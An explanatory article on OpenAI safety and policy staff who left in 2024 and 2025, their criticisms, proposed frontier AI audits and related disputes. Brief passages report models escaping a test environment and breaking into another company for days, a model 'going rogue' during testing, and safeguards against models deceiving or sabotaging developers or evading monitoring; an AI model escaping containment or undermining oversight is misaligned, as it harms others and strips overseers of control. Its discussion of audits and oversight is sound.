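# OpenAI safety and policy staff who left in 2024 and 2025, and their criticism of the company

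## OpenAI's safety teams and the departures of 2024

Between October 2024 and January 2025, four people who had worked on safety and policy at OpenAI announced that they had left and publicly explained why: Miles Brundage, Richard Ngo, Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler. Brundage wrote that no AI company was ready for the systems it was trying to build. Ngo and Campbell wrote short, partly affectionate farewells, and Adler later criticized specific practices at the company. Before these announcements, OpenAI had lost the two leaders of its best-known safety team, and its exit contracts had caused a scandal. Both events shaped how people read what the four wrote.

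### Nonprofit control and the crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in late 2015. Its charter commits it to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a way that "benefits all of humanity". According to the newsletter Obsolete, the company defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The founders argued that such a dangerous technology might need an unusual kind of company. They gave the nonprofit's board a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, according to a New Yorker passage by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reprinted in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*.

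Greg Brockman, an OpenAI cofounder and now its president, recalled in May 2024 that he and Ilya Sutskever, another cofounder, had needed far more capital than they could raise for a nonprofit, so they proposed a for-profit structure "in service of the mission". *OpenAI: Exodus* (Mowshowitz, 2024) collects this and other statements from that month. The nonprofit's board kept control and could dismiss the chief executive, an arrangement that Ngo, Campbell and other former employees later defended in a court filing. In its charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help it instead. Dario Amodei, then a safety lead at OpenAI and now head of its competitor Anthropic, had pressed for that clause. According to Tech Brew's summary of Farrow and Marantz's article, he found out as Microsoft's 2019 investment closed that Microsoft had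 obtained a veto over any merger with such a rival.

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that Sutskever, who was chief scientist and sat on the board, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. Sutskever had also compiled memos on Altman's conduct, one of which opens with a list of Altman's habits, the first being "Lying". The staff rebelled, investors joined them, and Altman was back five days later, according to Fortune (2025). Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part, and he and several others who had backed the dismissal left the board. An independent investigation of the allegations ended without a written report.

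Some of the safety staff concluded that the board could no longer check the chief executive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the loss of three safety-minded board members "sort of sealed the deal". He added that he had not seen what went on behind the scenes.

### The Superalignment team and the promised 20%

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Leike and Sutskever argued in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that this method would stop working for systems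 much smarter than people, because people could not reliably judge their answers.

They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then have it do the harder work using a very large amount of computing power. Before trusting such a researcher, the team would need ways to use AI to help evaluate other AI, and tools for finding bad behavior and its causes inside a model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods caught them. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike put the deadline at mid-2027.

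OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this effort. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn anonymously that it never received close to that share. It got a far smaller quarterly allocation, and OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for more chips. Farrow and Marantz later put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

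The wording of the pledge was ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last reading, giving the team 1% or 2% in the first year would not have broken the pledge. OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, which it expected many teams to work on. It had measured the 20% against what it held in July 2023, an amount that would look small by 2027. But none of this explains the refused requests, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Five of his sources said the shortage grew worse after the board crisis, while another disagreed, saying it had been a problem from the start.

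Sutskever never went back to work after Altman's return, and in mid-May 2024 he announced that he was leaving, saying he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". Leike's first announcement said only "I resigned." On 17 May he explained why in a series of posts on X. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported them the same day. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into security, monitoring and preparation for the next generations of models, and he was concerned that it was not on course to get those problems right. He blamed no one by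 name, and he told his former colleagues that he believed they could change the culture.

OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They emphasized rigorous testing of models under development much more than theoretical work on making later, more powerful models safe, and they did not address Leike's complaint about computing power.

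### The exit agreements

On the day of Leike's posts, Vox reported on the contracts that OpenAI gave to departing employees. The contracts included a non-disparagement agreement, which barred signers from criticizing the company, and forbade them to acknowledge that the agreement existed, so outsiders could not tell who had signed. According to Kahn, employees who refused to sign would forfeit their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay, and those who signed and then criticized OpenAI could lose it too.

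Kokotajlo, who had quit after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, refused to sign. According to Mowshowitz, he gave up equity worth 85% of his family's net worth by refusing. His online remarks about the decision helped reveal the contracts.

Altman replied that he had not known of the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that it was already rewriting its exit paperwork, and that worried former employees could contact him. Later in May, the company dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork, released former employees from it unless the obligation was mutual, and told them that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed.

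In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but that many of the risks they worried about were not yet covered by any law. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to let employees criticize them openly, provided trade secrets were protected. Their last and most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against anyone who makes confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

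Because of the contracts, praise and silence from staff leaving OpenAI before late May 2024 were both weak evidence of what they thought. Some of the commenters Mowshowitz collected took the lack of pleasantries in Leike's two-word announcement as a warning in itself. Another thought Sutskever's kind words might be sincere or might be a concession to pressure. Brundage, Ngo, Campbell and Adler all left after OpenAI had dropped the clause, so a reader can take their warmth, and the limits of their complaints, more nearly at face value, although they still owed the company confidentiality and still had friends there.

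Departures are easy to over-interpret. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* concluded that OpenAI's safety policies fell short of Campbell's standards, while acknowledging that she had not directly named any problem with them.

### Kokotajlo's count and the four who followed

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, about 16 remained. That is a loss of about 47 percent, or "nearly half". Some later articles reported more than half, which his figures do not support. The count is one former employee's and depends on whom he regarded as AGI safety staff. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned toward products, but said he could not speak to everyone's reasons. Some members of the old Superalignment team were still doing similar work elsewhere in the company.

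A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and that it welcomed rigorous debate about risk. Goldman also noted that some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought concern about AI as a threat to humanity was overblown.

Departures continued into the autumn. John Schulman, a cofounder who led alignment work, had left for Anthropic in August. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left in September, and Lilian Weng, a vice president for research and safety, left in November. The following sections cover the accounts of four people who left during the same months.

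| | Role at OpenAI | Time there | Departure | Where they explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness | More than six years | Announced 23 October 2024 | Substack |
| Richard Ngo | AI governance researcher | About three years | Announced 13 November 2024 | Message to colleagues, shared on X |
| Rosie Campbell | Safety and policy researcher | About three and a half years | Announced at the end of November 2024 | Message to colleagues, posted on Substack |
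| Steven Adler | Safety researcher, including tests for dangerous capabilities | Four years | Left in mid-November 2024, announced 27 January 2025 | X |

Press accounts blur some of these dates. Adler's exit was not reported until late January 2025, about ten weeks after he left, so he and Ngo left at about the same time. The departures were also connected. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* notes that Brundage was Ngo's manager. Campbell said she left partly because of Brundage's exit and the dissolution of his AGI Readiness team.

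### OpenAI's safety staff since then

OpenAI kept reorganizing its safety work. Aleksander Mądry, the head of the Preparedness team, which tested for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, moved to another post in July 2024. His successor had stepped down by April 2025, when Obsolete reported that OpenAI had moved safety governance to an internal committee under Sandhini Agarwal.

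Altman announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024, led by Joshua Achiam, and it took over some of the AGI Readiness team's projects. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded it, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's job was to promote the company's mission, while Superalignment had done technical research on controlling AI, so The Next Web overstates the likeness when it describes the team as Superalignment's successor.

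Achiam left in July 2026 after nearly nine years, and AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026) describes the farewell as calm. Agarwal left the same month, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left soon after. These exits are weaker evidence of a dispute over safety than those of 2024, because they coincided with a clear-out of senior executives before an expected stock market listing. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the clear-out mainly to business strategy.

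Altman had explained the rift that spring by telling Farrow and Marantz that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* treats this remark as the most telling account so far. He added that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". His explanation is about temperament and does not settle whether the company had kept its specific promises.

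In October 2026 David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay for The Atlantic, making a criticism similar to Leike's. He had spent three and a half years at the company and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and that the failures that come with this approach grow more serious as the models become more capable. His example was OpenAI's failure to stop its own AI from going rogue during testing.

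Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and said the problem was the rush from one launch to the next. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. A week later he told Simon that the "culture is broken" (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

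OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In the company's favor, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that same week because it failed the company's own safety tests.

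## Miles Brundage: readiness for AGI and the case for outside audits

Miles Brundage ran OpenAI's policy research and then, as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advised the executives and the board. He says his teams started the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. He also says they led the work on its first system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with new models. In October 2024 he explained his departure in a post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, and in a message to colleagues.

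### Why he left, and what he meant by "ready"

Brundage left OpenAI because he wanted to influence AI from outside the industry. He lacked time for research he thought important, and OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from anyone with a financial stake in them. Finally, he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He could not say which reason mattered most.

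Fortune (2024) described Brundage's complaint about publishing as a charge that OpenAI had increasingly restricted his research. In his own, milder account, he had not always agreed with the company's reviews of what staff could publish, but he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the policy. He concluded that "for me the constraints have become too much".

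Brundage's most widely noticed statement was that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't ready either. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models. Brundage used "ready" to mean prepared to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He disliked how the term AGI suggests a single threshold, and his team had been working on a scale of levels to replace it.

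Brundage did not think OpenAI's leaders would find the statement controversial. He also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready when it matters. The latter would depend on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He called recent additions to OpenAI's board a step in the right direction, but expected to spend the rest of his career working on the remaining gaps.

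In his message to staff, Brundage wrote that OpenAI would not make the right decisions "if we succumb to groupthink", and that they had an obligation to speak up, especially when it was hard. He said people nearly always overestimate how difficult it is to raise a concern. He also told them that decisions about internal deployment (the company's own use of its models) would become increasingly important.

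OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. Its economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, went to work under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. The other members joined various teams, and Brundage helped hand over some of their projects to Mission Alignment.

### Was it a disguised protest?

Some readers suspected that the polite tone hid a protest, and Obsolete's *End of an Era* made that case most fully. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion and was reportedly planning to become a for-profit company as a condition of keeping the money. Brundage had said in 2019 that OpenAI's nonprofit status was part of what attracted him. Obsolete also quoted a commenter on X who argued that an adviser with nothing left to tell the executives had probably found that they weren't listening. On this theory, Brundage might have held back because open criticism would scare other safety-minded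 people away from a company where they could make a difference. Obsolete acknowledged that he might simply have few complaints.

The post gives this theory little support. Brundage did not cite the restructuring as a reason for leaving. He thought that many or most people who could work at OpenAI should do so, and that safety and security work there was particularly valuable. He also said that his warning about companies cutting corners was not specifically about OpenAI. The company had offered his next project funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, with no review of what he published, though he had not decided whether to accept. The post should be read with some caution because Sam Altman, the chief executive, saw it before publication and was among the many people Brundage thanked for comments on earlier versions. It does establish that Brundage saw gaps at OpenAI,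 had told its leaders about them, and expected to achieve more on policy from outside.

### Policy requests and cooperation with China

Brundage wanted policymakers to move faster. He once argued that forecasting AI progress was a poor use of time, because many sensible policies did not depend on exact dates. He changed his mind after concluding that most policymakers would not act until they saw the situation as urgent. He asked Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees exports of advanced chips. He expected that within a few years at most, dozens of companies would have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks. That left little time to build new institutions, so he was particularly interested in using existing legal powers and shaping how the EU applied its AI Act.

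On China, Brundage disagreed with Altman and others who had said that democracies must win a race to build the most powerful AI. He thought treating AI as a zero-sum race made companies more likely to cut corners on safety and raised the risk of an attack on Taiwan, which is central to the supply of AI chips. He expected Western countries to stay ahead, but thought cooperation would be essential because autocratic countries still had enough hardware and know-how to build very sophisticated systems. He knew many people would call this naive, and replied that they had overlooked how often international cooperation had helped to manage catastrophic risks.

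Cooperation of this kind requires companies to prove that they are behaving safely. Brundage argued that developers are tempted to cut corners partly because they assume their rivals will and have no way to check. Companies need to offer this proof without giving away their secrets, a problem that has also held up arms control agreements. Brundage returned to it in his later work on auditing.

### The dispute over GPT-2

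In March 2025 Brundage publicly criticized a new OpenAI document, *How we think about safety and alignment*. He objected to a passage about GPT-2, a language model from February 2019 that could write a few coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had at first withheld the full model, citing the danger of misuse, and let selected news outlets try a demonstration. It then released a partial version and, months later, the whole model. Many academic researchers thought the fears were exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

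In the 2025 document, OpenAI attributed this caution to a belief it had since abandoned, that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. Under that belief, a developer could only practice for AGI by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On its new view, developers make the next system safe by releasing the current one, studying how people use it and adjusting, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

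Brundage had been closely involved in the decisions about GPT-2. His reply on X appears in Nolan (2025), *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He praised most of the document but said that it rewrote the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way". In his view, the launch was an early case of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He wrote that none of the caution had rested on a belief that AGI would come suddenly.

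He was more worried about the burden of proof. He felt the passage implied that concerns were alarmist unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and that without such evidence the company should "just keep shipping". He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. Evidence that strong may not exist for a new kind of system until after it has caused harm.

OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but other parts of the document support the company's position. OpenAI wrote that the "best time to act is before risks fully materialize" and committed to early precautions against risks that were not yet causing harm. It also foresaw models so risky that it might offer them only to trusted users. Brundage's fear therefore fits the tone of one passage better than OpenAI's stated policy, and he expressed it tentatively ("it feels as if").

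Brundage has the better case on the history, because a staged release with lessons along the way closely matches what OpenAI now recommends. The motive is harder to settle, because it depends on whether one trusts his recollection or an unsigned company text. OpenAI also seems to have softened the passage. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version in which the company "didn't release the model", while the text now online reads "initially didn't release". Mowshowitz adds that the 2019 critics wanted the full model released openly at once, which OpenAI could not have reversed if they had been wrong.

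### AVERI and what an auditor would see

In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit he had cofounded the year before. The think tank promotes outside audits of frontier labs and plans some pilot audits, but does not aim to become a regular auditor. In *The Launch of AVERI* he argued that people need not fear a catastrophe to want audits, because electricity and the internet both gave rise to industries that manage their risks, and AI gets less outside scrutiny than many ordinary technologies.

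The institute's main proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long paper with dozens of coauthors, including Steven Adler, who do not all endorse every claim in it. The paper defines a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously check a lab's safety and security claims, and its practices against relevant standards. It argues that publishing more cannot replace such audits, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret.

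Auditors would examine the whole company, because testing a single model can mislead. A lab might protect its public service well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, exposed to thieves, who could run the model without safeguards. Auditors would look at models still in development, models that only staff use, how the company allocates its computing power, and who makes safety decisions. They could read incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, interview staff, and test versions of a model with the safeguards removed. To protect secrets, they might work on the company's premises or on laptops it issued. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditors should draw a negative conclusion.

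### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ in how much they can prove, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

At AAL-1, auditors test one system, usually over a few weeks, and take most of what the company tells them on trust. They might report that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read its decision records, interview staff from several departments, and check that the model they examined is the one the public uses. This can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results.

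AAL-3 gives auditors full access to every model and the right to investigate anything that concerns them. They follow major decisions as the company makes them and check computing records for large, undisclosed training runs.

AAL-4 is for a company that may be trying to cheat. Several independent teams carry out unannounced inspections, test hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues borrow this level from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

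| Level | Duration | Rough cost | What it could miss | When feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
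| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Possibly late 2027 |

They say the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Both levels assume that the company is not lying, so these audits would do little to reassure people who strongly distrust the labs.

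### Who would demand audits, and who funds the idea

Brundage hopes much of the demand for audits will come without a legal requirement. Insurers could charge less to companies that pass an audit, business customers could insist on one before buying, and investors could ask for one before investing. Governments could require audits of the AI they buy, particularly for health and defense. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to make AI suppliers carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to find out how large those risks are.

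Some of the people behind the proposal would benefit from it. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business, and two of that company's staff coauthored the paper, which recommends a larger role for insurance. Other coauthors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already carry out such assessments. AVERI also takes money from current and former employees of frontier labs, though not from executives, and five AI companies, including OpenAI, have offered it free use of their models. Brundage disclosed the funders and the offers himself, and no single donor provides most of the budget. The recommendations on insurance and on hiring more auditors deserve extra scrutiny because of these ties, but the ties have little bearing on whether companies should check their own work.

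The practical objections are stronger, and the proposal's supporters raise several themselves. Few people have the skills to audit AI companies, and Brundage worries that rapid growth would lead auditors to turn out "zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. Auditors also have a motive to please the companies that pay them. Brundage and his colleagues would require cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the company to pay the auditor. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the one the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal.

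### A test case: GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

A dispute a few weeks after AVERI's launch shows how much an audit could have settled. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that at that risk level OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, and that the company had released the model without them.

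OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It argued that these safeguards applied only to models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

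Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. Its monitoring of internal use checked the model's behavior only afterward, so it could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for such safeguards. OpenAI also reported that US government testers had seen the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This is some evidence of autonomy but does not show how well the model could work unsupervised.

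An AAL-2 auditor could have read the records of the launch decision and determined whether OpenAI adopted its narrower interpretation before or after the model reached the High level. The auditor could also have rerun the substitute tests and reported how weak their evidence was. But nobody could have measured autonomy reliably without a good test, and the attorney general and the courts must decide what the framework means under SB 53.

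The argument resumed in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. The models reportedly operated on their own for days. The Midas Project's founder asked where the safeguards were now in Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...*. The incident strengthens the case for safeguards, but it involved later models, so it cannot show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

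### OpenAI's embedded assessors and the Illinois audits

OpenAI had already accepted outside checks in principle, writing in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that independent assessments help validate safety claims and "protect against blind spots". The dispute is over how much outsiders may see and publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

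On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice.

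OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) limit that power in Apollo's case. OpenAI may ask for cuts, even to the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

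Critics told NPR that this falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

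The pilot falls between the first two Assurance Levels. The assessors get access to training data, unreleased models and some staff discussions, which goes beyond AAL-1. But each assessor covers a narrow subject agreed with OpenAI, and no one will judge the company as a whole. An assessor with this kind of access could have tested the claims about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, but would have needed a wider assignment to examine the launch decision.

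The pilot is also voluntary. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first US state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues think a yearly review suits things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. They want the models themselves to be reviewed after each major release or serious incident, with continuous automated monitoring as well, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

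## Richard Ngo and Rosie Campbell: two farewell notes and a trial

Richard Ngo and Rosie Campbell both worked with Brundage on AI governance and announced their departures within six weeks of his. Their farewell notes were much shorter than his, and neither accused OpenAI of breaking a particular promise. They took a firmer position in 2025, when they signed a court filing defending nonprofit control. A year later, Campbell testified about the company.

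### Ngo's unanswered questions

Ngo had worked on AI safety since 2018, first at Google DeepMind and from 2021 at OpenAI. In the message he shared on 13 November 2024, he gave no single main reason for leaving, but said he had "a lot of unanswered questions" about the previous twelve months. These had made him less confident that his work at OpenAI would be good for the world in the long run.

He wrote this four days before the anniversary of Sam Altman's dismissal, so his twelve months included the board crisis, the end of the Superalignment team and the scandal over exit agreements. In the passages that Transformer quoted, he does not tie his doubts to any one of these events or allege wrongdoing, and his unanswered questions may have good answers.

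Ngo divided OpenAI's goal of "making AGI go well" into building AGI and making sure that it turns out well for the world. He had gradually realized how much harder it was to contribute to the second part. This could mean that the problem is hard for anyone, or that OpenAI was a poor place to work on it. He planned to continue with "mostly-independent" research on governance and alignment, which suggests that where he worked mattered to him, though he may have just wanted more freedom.

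He also said he had "really enjoyed" his time at OpenAI, "despite all the ups and downs". He expected the stakes to keep rising and hoped his colleagues would handle them with integrity and with clarity about which decisions "actually serve the mission".

### Campbell's farewell and her four pieces of advice

Campbell joined in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for OpenAI's API, which lets other companies build products on its models. She later moved to policy research, where she worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, how to govern AI agents, and digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences). She was glad that OpenAI had supported this "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research".

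With Brundage gone and the AGI Readiness team dissolved, Campbell no longer saw a place for herself to continue that work at OpenAI. She wrote that this broke her heart a little, and that she could pursue the mission more effectively from outside. Her complaint is the most concrete in either note, but it concerns one kind of research, and she did not say that any OpenAI product was unsafe.

Campbell was also "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the past year and by the loss of many people who had shaped the company's culture. She did not name the shifts, and she acknowledged that change is inevitable as a company grows. She called it a privilege to have worked with exceptional people and said she hoped OpenAI could strengthen what had made it special to her.

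She left her colleagues four pieces of advice:

- Remember that the mission is not simply to "build AGI", because much remains to be done to ensure that it benefits humanity.
- Take seriously the possibility that the current approach to safety might not be sufficient for the far more powerful systems that could arrive this decade.
- Try to say true things, even when they are inconvenient or hard to face.
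- Act with appropriate gravity, because "what we're building is not just another tech product".

The first of these makes nearly the same distinction as Ngo's note. Campbell's warning about safety methods, which sounds like the sharpest criticism, is much the same as what OpenAI itself announced when it founded the Superalignment team, and she was asking her colleagues to keep believing it.

### The former employees' brief and the campaign against the restructuring

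In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have received shares but given up control. Elon Musk, a cofounder who had donated $38 million and by then ran a competitor, xAI, was already suing OpenAI over its move away from its charitable origins.

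In April 2025 twelve former employees submitted an amicus brief in Musk's case, a filing in which people outside a lawsuit offer the court information or argument. The group included Ngo, Campbell, Steven Adler and Daniel Kokotajlo, but not Brundage.

They argued that nonprofit control was essential to the mission because a board that answered to a charity could put safety ahead of profit. A company that answered to investors would be tempted to cut corners on safety and concentrate the benefits of AGI among its shareholders, and would have little reason to honor the charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival. The former employees added that OpenAI's leaders had used the nonprofit structure to recruit people like them, so abandoning it would betray staff who had joined because of it.

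Todor Markov, one of the twelve, went further in a separate declaration, alleging that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the non-disparagement agreements and that the charter was a smokescreen to attract and keep idealistic staff. Altman had denied knowing about the equity provision. Markov had inside knowledge, but by then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor, which gave him an interest in the dispute. The other signers may not have shared his view of Altman's character.

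OpenAI answered that its nonprofit would continue to exist and that its mission would stay the same. It also pointed out that Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked, was a public benefit corporation too. The comparison of legal forms is fair, but the former employees were worried that the nonprofit would lose control, which could happen even if it continued to exist.

Later that month a group of former employees, AI researchers and legal scholars made a similar argument in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In May OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that would have ended nonprofit control. The two attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring in October 2025, on conditions that became important again after Musk's case failed.

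### Campbell's testimony

Musk's claims went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. His lawyers called Campbell as a witness on 7 May.

She testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her time there, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. She said it would be difficult to achieve the mission without the work that the AGI Readiness and Superalignment teams had done.

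This partly explains the "shifts" she left unnamed in 2024. Her testimony was consistent with her farewell note, though she gave it 18 months later, in answer to lawyers' questions. Press reports of the testimony also confuse the dates. The Mendocino Voice reported that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both teams, but Superalignment had ended in May and AGI Readiness in October. In her own post, Campbell wrote about the end of AGI Readiness as something that had already happened.

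On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive computing power, like that OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The mission's wording supports her, because it commits OpenAI to ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. OpenAI could reply that some safety work, including the capability tests Campbell had worked on, requires access to the most advanced models, which someone has to fund.

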